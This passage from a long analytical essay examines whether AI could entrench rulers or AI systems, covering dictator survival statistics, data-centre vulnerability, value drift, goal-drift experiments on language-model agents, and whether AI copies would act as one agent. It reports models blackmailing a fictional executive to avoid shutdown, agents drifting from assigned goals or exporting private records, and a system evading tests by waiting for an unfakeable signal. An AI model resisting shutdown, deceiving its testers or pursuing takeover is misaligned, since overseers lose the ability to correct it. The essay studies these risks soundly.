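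Sandberg says he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to databases of political leaders, to estimate how much factors such as age raise or lower a leader's risk of losing power at any moment. He then removed the effect of age. The average dictator had ruled for about 12 years, so four more would be an increase of a third. A new dictator is at high risk because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Few dictators stay in power long enough to die of natural causes. Milan Svolik, cited by Kokkonen and Sundell, similarly found that most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and that members of the ruling elite arranged more than two-thirds of those exits.

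Caplan and Sandberg can both be right, because an average says little about the most secure rulers. Suppose ageing ends every reign after 30 years, and a ruler also has a constant annual risk *h* of losing power in some other way. His average reign is

(1 − e⁻³⁰ʰ) / h

years with ageing, and 1/h years without it.

| Annual risk of losing power | Average reign with ageing | Average reign without ageing |
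|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 26 years | 100 years |

If 95 dictators in 100 are in the top row and five are in the bottom row, ending ageing raises the average reign from about 10 years to about 14.5. This is close to Sandberg's result, although the numbers are invented. Secure dictators, such as Stalin and Mao, account for nearly all of the increase, because the five in this group each gain 74 years while the other 95 each gain six months.

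Jones and Olken provide some evidence that the most extreme rulers are different. In a side analysis of leaders who died naturally or by accident, they found that an autocrat's death made institutional change more likely, but the effect was much smaller than for assassinations and appeared only in extreme autocracies.

The example also shows why the human limits should be judged together. For a dictator with a 10% annual risk of overthrow, a cure for ageing adds half a year to his expected time in power. Cutting the risk of overthrow to 1% adds 16 years, and doing both adds 90. If obedient AI protected a dictator from coups, his lifespan would become the main limit on his rule, and a longer life would extend that rule far more than it would have for any dictator in Sandberg's data.

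### Software that does not age

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the simplest case that AI would escape both limits. An AI system would not age, and if its owner stored copies in many places, no accident or assassin could destroy it. If each of *n* storage sites has an independent chance *p* of being destroyed before anyone can replace its copy, the chance of losing every copy is pⁿ. With ten sites and a 10% chance at each, that is one in ten billion.

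Computers can also protect a stored file against gradual damage. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value wherever they differ, the chance of an error in any bit falls from one in a million to about three in a trillion. Better methods need much less extra space.

These calculations assume that failures are independent, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that large disasters break that assumption. They argue that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy every copy. A natural disaster could threaten civilisation everywhere mainly by filling the air with enough dust to block the sun for a few years, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power could wait for the dust to settle. A deliberate attacker is more dangerous because he can look for all ten sites and strike them on the same day.

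An AI system's hardware, unlike its software, wears out much faster than a human body. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips and memory caused many of them. The training still succeeded because engineers and automatic systems replaced failed parts and restarted it from saved copies. An AI system could outlive any person in the same way, but only if someone or something kept supplying new parts. Without new chips, most of its machines would probably stop working within a decade or two.

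### Data centres as targets

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The drive is easy to hide, but the model can do nothing until somebody loads it into a suitable computer. Running it at a useful speed takes a server with perhaps eight specialised chips. A small office could run such a server, which draws about 12 kilowatts including cooling.

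An AI would need data centres, rather than a single server, to govern the world. They would run the copies that read a population's messages, plan a war and direct millions of robots. The largest data centres are hard to hide. In 2026 they each draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and few sites are near that size. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates their capacity partly from public satellite images that show the cooling equipment. An air force could use such images to find the buildings.

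At 12 kilowatts per server, a one-gigawatt site could power about 80,000 servers. If an attack destroyed the site and one server survived elsewhere, the model would be intact but could do only about 1/80,000 of its former work. A human ruler who survives an attack can usually still act, but an AI system could survive and lose nearly all of its ability to act.

An attacker could disable a data centre without hitting its buildings, because it needs transformers, power lines and usually water, much of which lies outside the fence. A data centre also needs replacement chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A long war over Taiwan could therefore weaken every large AI system in the world, including those that nobody was trying to harm.

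Hobbes's argument therefore applies to AI in an altered form. A lone assassin could do almost nothing to a system that ran in twenty countries, but an alliance of states might destroy or disconnect most of its data centres, and the threat to do so might restrain whoever relied on them. Spreading the system widely would protect it best from attack, but it would also put most of the sites on land that other governments controlled, where police could seize them without a military attack. Keeping all the sites in one friendly country would avoid this but make them easier to attack together.

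This weakness would matter most during a bid for power, while the actor's machines were still exposed. An actor that had already won could put data centres underground, build its own chip factories and use robots for repairs. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that a dominant institution could cheaply watch anyone who might build weapons of mass destruction.

A bloc of different AI systems would have some extra protection. Its members would probably run in separate data centres with separate owners, so one raid or one company's decision would remove only part of the bloc. They would probably still depend on the same few chip suppliers.

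### Models that their owners retire

So far, AI models have mostly gone out of use because their owners withdrew them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after releasing it. By comparison, European kings under primogeniture reigned for almost 22 years on average. Companies withdraw models because newer ones are better or cheaper to run, and because keeping an old model available takes up chips that could run a new one for customers. A model in commercial use therefore has a much shorter working life than most dictators, even though its file could last indefinitely.

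A company that stores a withdrawn model can restart it years later with its abilities unchanged, whereas a human ruler's death is permanent. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, many paying customers complained, and the company restored it for them within days. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company existed. Whoever controls the stored parameters and the chips needed to run them still decides whether a model is restarted.

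No company can withdraw an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download. Once thousands of people have the file, it will probably survive as long as computers do. This durability gives the model no power, since each owner runs it on their own machines for their own purposes.

An AI system trying to rule would have to stop people from replacing it, or make sure that its replacement had the same aims. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. The experiments show that a model can resist being replaced even though it has no body and does not age, but not how often models would resist in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situation to leave few other options. Resistance could also fail, since an owner who can cut the power has a strong advantage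 over a system that cannot yet defend its data centre.

A person who commands obedient AI would not have this problem. He could replace old models with better ones and keep ruling as long as the new models obeyed him, but he would need to protect his own body.

### A human ruler with AI protection

AI could make a ruler harder to kill. It could watch every camera around a palace, check food and visitors, and search private messages for signs of a plot. A ruler who trusted it could also spend less time near people, governing from a bunker and speaking to the public by video while AI agents delivered his orders.

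Some kinds of attack would remain hard to prevent. In Jones and Olken's data, lone attackers made 59% of the attempts, and someone who tells nobody about his plan leaves few messages to intercept. Assassins could also use AI. Guns killed the leader in about 30% of attempts and explosives in only 7%, but a bomb was safer for the attacker because he could set it off from a distance. A small drone that recognises a face could be as accurate as a gun and as safe for the attacker as a remote bomb. In 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, during a speech in Caracas. He was unhurt, but the attack did not require an assassin in the crowd. Nobody knows whether AI will help guards more than attackers, though a ruler with far better AI than his enemies would have the advantage.

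In 2008, Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so catching more of them would have added little. The real danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, who behaved loyally until they reached the top. Caplan thought brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose them. AI may offer a simpler method. A system given everything an official wrote or said for thirty years might detect doubts that his colleagues had missed, though it would also misidentify many loyal people as sceptics, a mistake Stalin made on a huge scale while staying in power.

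Ageing is a harder problem for a human ruler, and rank has done little to solve it. Batinti (2025) found that European monarchs of the last three centuries lived 5.2 to 7.1 years longer than other royals and the general population. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medical progress may explain the rise, but dictators may also have become better at avoiding removal.

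Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AGI could speed up medical research enough to end human ageing. Even very capable AI would struggle to speed up testing, since the only direct way to learn whether a treatment adds thirty years to a life is to wait. Researchers could instead measure signs of ageing in the blood or cells, but a 70-year-old dictator who relied on those results would risk dying if the signs turned out to be the wrong ones.

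A longer life expectancy could strengthen a ruler well before he outlived a normal lifespan. His supporters would have less reason to look for a new patron, and he would have more reason to invest. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, found that economic growth falls as a dictator's time horizon gets shorter. A ruler who expected another two centuries in power might take better care of his economy and so compete better with other states.

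But a ruler who never aged would also lose the patient heir on whom primogeniture depends. A prince who is 22 years younger than his father will usually inherit if he waits. If his father never ages, waiting no longer helps, and a coup becomes his only route to the throne. Generals and ministers hoping for promotion would be in a similar position. Sandberg's calculation leaves this out, because it assumes that rivals would behave as they do now, when they know they can gain by waiting. Unless obedient AI helped prevent coups, a cure for ageing might even shorten some reigns.

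A ruler who could not avoid death might leave power to an AI system instead of a human heir. If the system truly obeyed him, it would not try to take power early, and his supporters would know what to expect after his death. But once dead, he could not tell the system what he wanted or correct its misunderstandings, and the people who maintained it might start giving it their own orders.

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses a more radical possibility, whole-brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain. Engineers could copy and store the emulation like any other file. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be the same person, but a ruler who mainly wanted his policies to continue might not care. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain. An emulated ruler would also need chips and electricity to govern, just as an AI system would.

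## Value drift in people, institutions and AI systems

A ruler who never aged, or who left power to a machine, could still lose his original purpose if his aims or the machine's aims changed. Value drift is a change of aims that the earlier self would have rejected, and it is easy to confuse with other changes and failures. Suppose a ruler orders a governor to keep a province fed. The governor may learn that wheat rots in the local climate and plant rice instead. He may misread the order and save the grain for the army. Or he may have been stealing grain and selling it since he arrived. His aims haven't changed in any of these cases. A governor whose values drift might at first want to feed people, post soldiers along the roads to protect the grain carts, and after ten years care more about holding the roads than about whether anyone eats.

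A clearer letter would correct the misunderstanding, and an honest auditor might catch the thief. The governor whose values have drifted is harder to deal with, because he may sincerely believe he is still doing his duty.

### Why aims change

People's aims change with hunger, age, social pressure, and new facts or arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* attributes this to evolution, which gave people a set of drives that usually led to surviving children, rather than the single aim of having children. The drives that help a hungry teenager differ from those that help a well-fed grandparent. An AI system has no body to starve or age, and developers who understood how training forms a system's aims might avoid rewarding it for giving in to social pressure. Changes caused by new facts and arguments are harder to prevent, because a system that could not take them in would be useless.

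An institution can drift even if none of its members change their minds. A nine-judge court may reverse its own doctrine after one judge retires and is replaced. If each group of leaders picks successors who keep 95% of its aims and replace the rest, only about 60% of the founders' aims survive ten handovers (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). New technology can also favour some values over others. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of farming, which brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy.

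The Chinese Communist Party shows how far an institution can drift from its original aims without losing power. It won the civil war in 1949 intending to end private ownership of land and industry, and by the end of 1956 it had put nearly all farms into cooperatives and nearly all private firms under state control. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping's reforms reversed much of this. In 2002 the party changed its rules to admit private business owners, and in 2004 the legislature it controls amended the constitution to protect private property. The party kept its name, its monopoly on power and Mao's portrait over Tiananmen Square throughout.

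Deng presented markets as a better way to build a strong socialist China, which would mean the party had only learned something about economics. But Mao had twice removed him from office, and Mao's supporters had denounced him for taking the capitalist road. The party's earlier leaders had therefore considered something like the new policy and rejected it, so the change counts as drift by the definition above. The case also shows that people involved in a change may honestly disagree about whether it altered their aim or only their method.

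### How software could keep its aims fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could avoid value drift. It would first need a sufficiently detailed record of its founders' aims. Writing is a poor way to keep one, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about technologies they never saw. The institution could instead store a mind, either an emulation of a founder's brain or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about borderline cases. If the aim was to preserve democracy, officials a thousand years later could start up the stored system and ask whether a particular emergency law was acceptable.

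The institution can protect that record with spare copies and distant backups, as it would an AI system's parameters. Calculations need protection too, because a fault in one step could corrupt every later step. One method is to break a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common result. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it doubles when a calculation grows from a million steps to a trillion.

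An AI system that works in the world, unlike one that sits unused, has to learn, and what it learns might change its aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore want the institution to give the most authority to the systems that have changed least. For jobs that need little background, it could reset an AI system to a tested state every day or every hour. Shulman had earlier proposed replacing copies before they diverge, an idea that Robin Hanson disputed.

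Some jobs, such as research, need months of accumulated experience. Copies that had read much less could supervise the researcher and approve each new design. They might not understand every choice, but they would only need to stop the catastrophic ones. Other systems would keep testing the researcher in simulated crises and examine its internal computations for warning signs, such as an attempt to work out whether it was being tested. A system could still get past these tests by waiting for a signal its testers can't fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem they can't solve. The proposed remedy is to supervise a system closely whenever such a signal appears.

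Most of the machines could try to do what a central interpreter recommended, and ask it when they were unsure, without needing to carry the founders' full aims themselves. This would stop distant branches from developing their own versions of the aims, but a mistake by the interpreter would spread everywhere. The institution could use several interpreters and make them settle their disagreements before anyone acted.

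Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that constantly resetting and testing human minds would be seriously wrong, and that doing the same to AI systems might be wrong too. They describe these methods anyway because an unscrupulous ruler might use them.

### When a vote among copies helps

An institution could also ask several copies to judge a case separately and follow the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of judging wrongly because of some accident in its recent experience, and these accidents are independent. A majority of three fails if two or three copies are wrong, which has a probability of

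3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. A majority of five fails if at least three are wrong:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

That is about 1 in 100,000. Two extra copies have made failure thirty times less likely.

The calculation does not hold when the copies can all be wrong for the same reason. Identical copies that receive the same misleading report will usually draw the same false conclusion. Suppose half of each copy's 1% risk comes from reports that mislead all of them. The majority of five is then wrong about 5 times in 1,000, roughly 500 times as often as before. Adding a hundred more copies would hardly change this.

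*AGI and Lock-in* recommends voting among copies only as a remedy for drift that is effectively random. For shared errors, it suggests giving each copy a different summary of the case, with the evidence in a different order, and letting some copies advise on how to brief the others. These measures should help when the errors come from how the facts are presented, but they would do little about a false claim that appears in every summary or a flaw that all the copies have had since training.

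### Change that comes from learning correctly

Error correction makes sure that a computer runs its program exactly, but a program that learns can run exactly as written and still end up with different aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise this problem themselves.

How serious value drift is depends partly on whether a system's aims are stored separately from what it learns. If they were in a separate file, such as a formula that scored every possible outcome, the system could learn anything without changing them, and protecting the file would be enough to prevent drift. Human values seem instead to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so an experience that changes how people think may also change what they want. Today's language models are more like people in this respect, since training a model in a new skill adjusts the same parameters that produce its values.

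The world can also change in ways that leave old aims unclear. Suppose an institution's founders told it to let the citizens decide every important matter, and engineers later learn to copy human minds. If one citizen makes a thousand copies of himself, even an institution that has preserved its instructions perfectly might not know whether to give him a thousand votes.

*AGI and Lock-in* replies that the institution could brief fresh copies of its stored interpreter and ask for their verdict. It would suspect drift, rather than sensible learning, if the better-informed system now plainly contradicted the original values. It would also suspect drift if a less-informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, was sure that the better-informed system had broken a rule that should never be broken, or if a copy's verdict depended on the order in which it had heard the arguments. These tests are useful,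 but they favour the original view, because a copy that has heard only a summary of a good new argument may mistake it for corruption.

Resetting systems often has drawbacks too. A general who forgot the war every night would command poorly, even if he stayed loyal. Formation Research, a group that looks for ways to prevent harmful lock-in, proposes forced restarts to weaken an AI dictator, because its goals would return to an earlier state that no longer fitted the world. Resets that an institution plans itself are less dangerous, since it can choose when they happen and what to tell the system afterwards.

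For some work, fresh starts may help. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of coding agents in which one long session at first improved results faster than repeated independent attempts, but fell behind as it grew. Splitting the same budget among several shorter sessions could do better. Fresh starts may help less in a long negotiation or a military campaign, which may not make sense to a newcomer the way a coding problem does.

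As a last resort, a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid whatever was causing its values to drift. It could train simple AI systems to recognise dangerous arguments and keep them from other AI systems, stop all work in philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no unfamiliar dilemmas arose. Even an incoherent set of values might last this way, because the institution would prevent anyone from discovering the incoherence.

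Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their case solid on storing information and resisting outsiders, but somewhat less certain on aligning AI and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, though they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation.

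Only an actor that had already won could safely stagnate. One that still had rivals would have to keep learning and adopting new technology, or it would fall behind. But its bid for power might take only a few years, and its AI systems would need to keep their aims only that long. At this stage, how fast AI agents drift in ordinary work therefore matters more than whether they could stay the same for a million years.

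### Experiments on AI agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) manage an investment fund in a simulated stock market. The agent's goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, was set in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and investor emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly ordered it to change.

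The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of the agent's budget invested in line with its goal, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift). When the system prompt only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other goal.

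Agents did worse in another version, where they had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters as a means of reducing emissions later, and then switch back to the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, even though it had sometimes processed more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text) by then. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were generally more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy prohibited ones.

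The agents resemble the governor who came to care about the roads, but their drift may have a simpler cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The agents were apparently continuing whatever pattern they saw in their past replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

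Newer models do better at the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these drifted in 30 quarters under pressure. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini mostly continued in the wrong direction over the next ten. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably went back to the assigned goal.

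Different companies trained Qwen3 and Gemini, but the same record misled both models. An institution that had models from several developers vote on its decisions would still need to check the information given to all of them.

The drift also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths in the queue and messages from staff pressured it to treat the sickest first. Most models followed the instruction for all 45 steps. When models were given a record of GPT-4o mini drifting from the instruction and had to continue from there, only Qwen3 clearly failed to recover. Each condition was run only five times, so small differences between models may be due to chance. In this test, resisting drift also meant continuing to follow a cruel rule.

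A ruler would want to be the only person who could change his agents' goals. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from seeking profit to cutting emissions after 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually carried on with the old goal. An agent that did this would keep following the ruler's first orders after he had changed his mind.

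*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks closer to ordinary office work. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each handled 12 programming requests in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule, for example, was to skip a security check to make a payment system faster. The code contained comments arguing against the rule, some written as friendly tips from a colleague and others as warnings from an outside auditor.

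The agents were much more likely to break a rule that went against security or privacy than one that protected security or privacy. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed an instruction to skip a security check, but by the ninth request it disobeyed in every run. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception on privacy, and under pressure it sometimes exported personal records it had been told to anonymize. Each condition had ten runs.

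In the cases that favoured security, the model's deeper values probably did not drift. It may have started by following an order that conflicted with its training and gradually gone back to what training had taught it. This tendency would be stabilising for an AI system acting on aims it acquired in training. But if a president's orders conflicted with his machines' training, their obedience on the first day would be poor evidence that they would still obey a week later. Opponents who could write messages for the machines to read might speed up the change.

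Much longer runs bring other problems. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a destructive loop, from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to the model's working memory filling up. They are mainly failures of competence, since a model in such a loop is not pursuing any new aim very well. But long runs can also cause true goal drift, according to the survey, because software often compresses an agent's record to save space, which can silently erase parts of it.

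All of these experiments tested goals written into a prompt, mostly in models from 2024 and 2025. Agents sometimes lost an assigned goal within a few dozen steps, though newer models and clearer instructions reduced the risk. The experiments cannot show whether a model would keep the aims it acquired in training over years of work.

### From one model version to the next

Resetting a model to its original state no longer protects against value drift once its owner has replaced it with a different model. An actor with rivals would have to upgrade often, and each upgrade, like a succession between rulers, could bring a change in values.

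In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 language models questions based on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, with 150,000 queries to each model. They scored the answers on ten values, such as security, tradition and power. Successive models from the same developer scored differently. Stimulation, a taste for novelty and challenge, scored highest for all six OpenAI models in the main comparison, but the next two values were universalism and achievement for GPT-4o, and hedonism and universalism for GPT-5.

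Zhang and colleagues also found that models' answers became more tightly grouped from early generations to later ones, such as from GPT-2 to GPT-5. This suggests that newer training gives a model more definite values, even if they differ from the previous model's. The trend is not steady, however. On their measure of spread, GPT-5 scored 0.150 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.099. Survey answers are also weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had power.

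A new AI model could pass every test of agreement with the old one and still have preferences that are easier to change. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) studied models that had reached similar preferences through different sequences of post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. When the experimenters tried to shift those preferences without altering the models' parameters, some models changed their answers more easily than others, depending largely on the preferences they had acquired in the first stage.

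Stroganov (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, a study in which six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts. Each started with an empty prompt, wrote a new one, tried it out in conversations, and left a message for the next version. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through repeated rewriting, including a 101-round run of GPT-4o. But the models' parameters never changed, so each run had the same trained model writing every version. Stroganov also measured only the content of the prompts, not how the models then behaved.

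*AGI and Lock-in* suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than the last, and having many copies of the old one check its decisions. This might work if the old systems together could understand what the new one was doing. It would also slow upgrades, and a rival that skipped the checks could get ahead. The institution could avoid the problem entirely by never improving its AI, but only if it had no serious competitors. In a bloc of different AI systems, each member would upgrade on its own schedule, and its partners could end up dealing with a successor with different goals.

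The aims of a person in command of obedient AI would keep changing as he aged, listened to flatterers or grew used to power, and the AI would carry out each new aim as faithfully as the last. He could order it to hold him to his present aims, but it would then have to disobey him if he later changed his mind.

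## Whether copies of one AI system would act as one agent

An AI system whose aims never changed could still come into conflict with its own copies. Much of the argument that AI would escape human limits assumes that it wouldn't. Wei Dai's economy under one AGI, Patel's firm run by copies of its chief executive and PauseAI's takeover scenario all treat a set of copies as a single actor. This assumption combines three claims:

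- Copies have the same dispositions, so they behave alike in the same situation.
- Copies want the same outcome.
- Copies coordinate well.

Each claim can be true without the others. Suppose a company gives two copies of a model different programming jobs, and each copy wants its own job to succeed. Their dispositions are identical, since each would do what the other does if they swapped jobs. But if the company has only enough computing power to finish one job, the copies are rivals. Philosophers call such an aim indexical, because what it refers to depends on who has it. Two princes who each want to be king have the same indexical aim, and they may go to war over it.

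Now suppose both copies want the company's whole project to succeed. Neither has a reason to sabotage the other, but they may still coordinate badly. Both may fix the same fault and overwrite each other's work, or each may leave it to the other. Being alike can make this worse, because copies with the same information tend to make the same choice even when the work requires different ones. Choosing at random only partly solves this. If 100 copies each pick one of 100 jobs at random, the chance that nobody picks a particular job is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 37 jobs go undone. A list of who does what would solve this, but someone has to write it and keep it up to date.

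Copies can also coordinate without wanting the same outcome. The two programmers could agree to take turns on the company's computers, as strangers might. So evidence that copies work well together does not show that they share an aim.

### Why copies might sacrifice themselves

The best-known argument that copies would act almost as one agent predates today's language models and concerns emulations of human brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. Emulations are a hard case for this argument, because an emulated person might fear death as much as anyone else.

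Emulations would be more productive if they accepted deletion. An employer could save an emulated worker's state when she was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards, so that no copy worked tired. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. The gains from training could be larger still. The employer could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, delete all but the best, and start the next round from those. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to avoid both procedures.

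Shulman expected market competition to favor superorganisms. Employers would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of running a copy, and then even a modest productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid everyone else for hardware. A country that banned superorganisms might quickly fall behind one that allowed them, since he thought an economy of emulations might double every few weeks.

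Some people might agree to be copied and deleted on these terms. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person would survive. Someone who believes this might think that being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

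Shulman also gives a reason why selfish emulations might produce unselfish copies. Suppose an emulation cares only about its own future selves and is about to split into two copies. It cares equally about both, so it does best if each copy cares as much about the other as about itself. It therefore has a reason to adopt those values before it splits, which would replace its indexical aim with one that both copies share.

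A government could use the same methods to staff an army and a bureaucracy. It would put an emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, inspect its software directly and save the version that proved loyal. It could then run billions of copies of that version as soldiers, police and officials, and replace each with a fresh copy after a short period of work, before its values could drift. There might be enough copies to assign one to every other resident. Shulman noted that such a state could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

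Shulman gives the example of a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, each of whom would have a 90% chance of dying. Shulman argues that it would be no worse for a superorganism than the routine deletion and replacement of its copies, because new copies could fill new hardware as soon as it was built.

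The example depends on rapid rebuilding. Recovering from a 90% loss takes about 3.3 doublings, since 2³·³ ≈ 10. If the economy doubled every three weeks, recovery would take about ten weeks. At the world economy's present growth rate of about 3% a year, it would take nearly 80 years, and a third power could attack in the meantime. Even if rebuilding were slow, a superorganism's willingness to accept enormous losses would make its threats more believable.

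### The case for contracts

Robin Hanson, who has written about emulations since the 1990s, answered this argument in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He doubts that shared values are easy to achieve, because evolution and competition between organisations have both produced strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. For example, the parts of one brain share more values than the members of a species, and the members of a firm share more than the citizens of a nation. He argues, as he also told Wei Dai, that shared values do not guarantee good coordination, which depends on many other things.

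He also thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that is very easy to copy. If values cannot be separated from the rest of the mind, copies that adapt to different work may also develop different values, and finding and correcting those differences could take a lot of work.

Regularly replacing copies with fresh ones avoids this problem but makes it harder to keep specialized skills. Suppose one copy spends a year as a surgeon and another as a tank commander. There may be no easy way to combine what both have learned in one mind. A superorganism that allows only one version has to choose a generalist, which may be much worse at each job than the best specialist.

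Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman describes at lower cost. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that each copy would start with a certain amount of money and live only until it could no longer pay for its hardware. The copies would not need to be devoted to a group. Society would need property rights anyway to stop emulations from robbing or enslaving unrelated ones, and applying them among copies of one person would add little to the cost.

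This answers the economic part of Shulman's argument well, but it works less well for war and politics. Contracts need someone to enforce them, and conspirators cannot sue an accomplice who backs out. Shulman had noted that superorganisms could coordinate where legal methods were unavailable, as they would be in an attempt to seize world power.

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that workers who are all copies of one highly trained emulation would find it a bit easier to agree. But he concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, and has given no reason to expect one the size of the world. However, an organisation could dominate without including everyone, as long as it was stronger than any coalition against it. A great deal therefore depends on how much larger these organisations would be, and neither Hanson nor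 Shulman gives a number.

### From emulations to language models

Language models make some of Shulman's steps easier. Their owners already copy, save, test and delete them, and a copy usually stops running when its task ends. A copy doesn't need a theory of personal identity to accept this, although models in Anthropic's staged experiments sometimes resisted replacement. Hanson's point about specialists applies less to skills a model learned in training, because one model can write software, translate and answer legal questions. It still applies to what a copy learns while working, which stays in that copy's own record unless someone summarises it for the other copies or uses it in further training.

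The biggest difference is that an emulation would keep the aims of the person it was copied from, while a language model gets many of its aims from its instructions. If a buyer and a seller each ask the same model to negotiate for them, two copies with identical parameters will bargain against each other. Copies of a tested, saved model can therefore share the same dispositions without sharing the same goal.

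A president with obedient AI can give a million copies one aim by sending them all the same order. A misaligned AI system would have nobody to do this. Its copies would share an aim only if training had given them one that meant the same thing in every copy, such as "this company should control the world's chips". An aim such as "I should keep running" would refer to a different copy in each case, so the copies would compete whenever hardware was scarce.

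Sceptics about AI takeover similarly object that nobody has given a strong reason why copies should automatically unite, since copies may have indexical aims, meaning aims that refer to the copy itself. They also doubt that there will be as many true copies as people assume. Several developers train separate models, and each adapts its models into versions with different further training and tools. This is a fair objection to treating all AI systems, or even all of one company's products, as a single actor, but it is weaker against one large deployment, such as an army's million robots running the same software.

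*AGIs as collectives* compares a group of AI systems with a single system that can do as much intellectual work. It suggests that the group would probably be less goal-directed, because its members may pull in different directions. But competition within the group could also push it toward dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes people more dangerous to chimpanzees. Developers might find a group harder to correct through training, because they may not know which member caused a poor result. Training may also discourage a member from learning a useful skill if its early attempts get in the others' way and lower the score. On the other hand, a group can change its own rules for working together, which the essay argues is much easier than rearranging the parts of a single mind.

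### Games between copies

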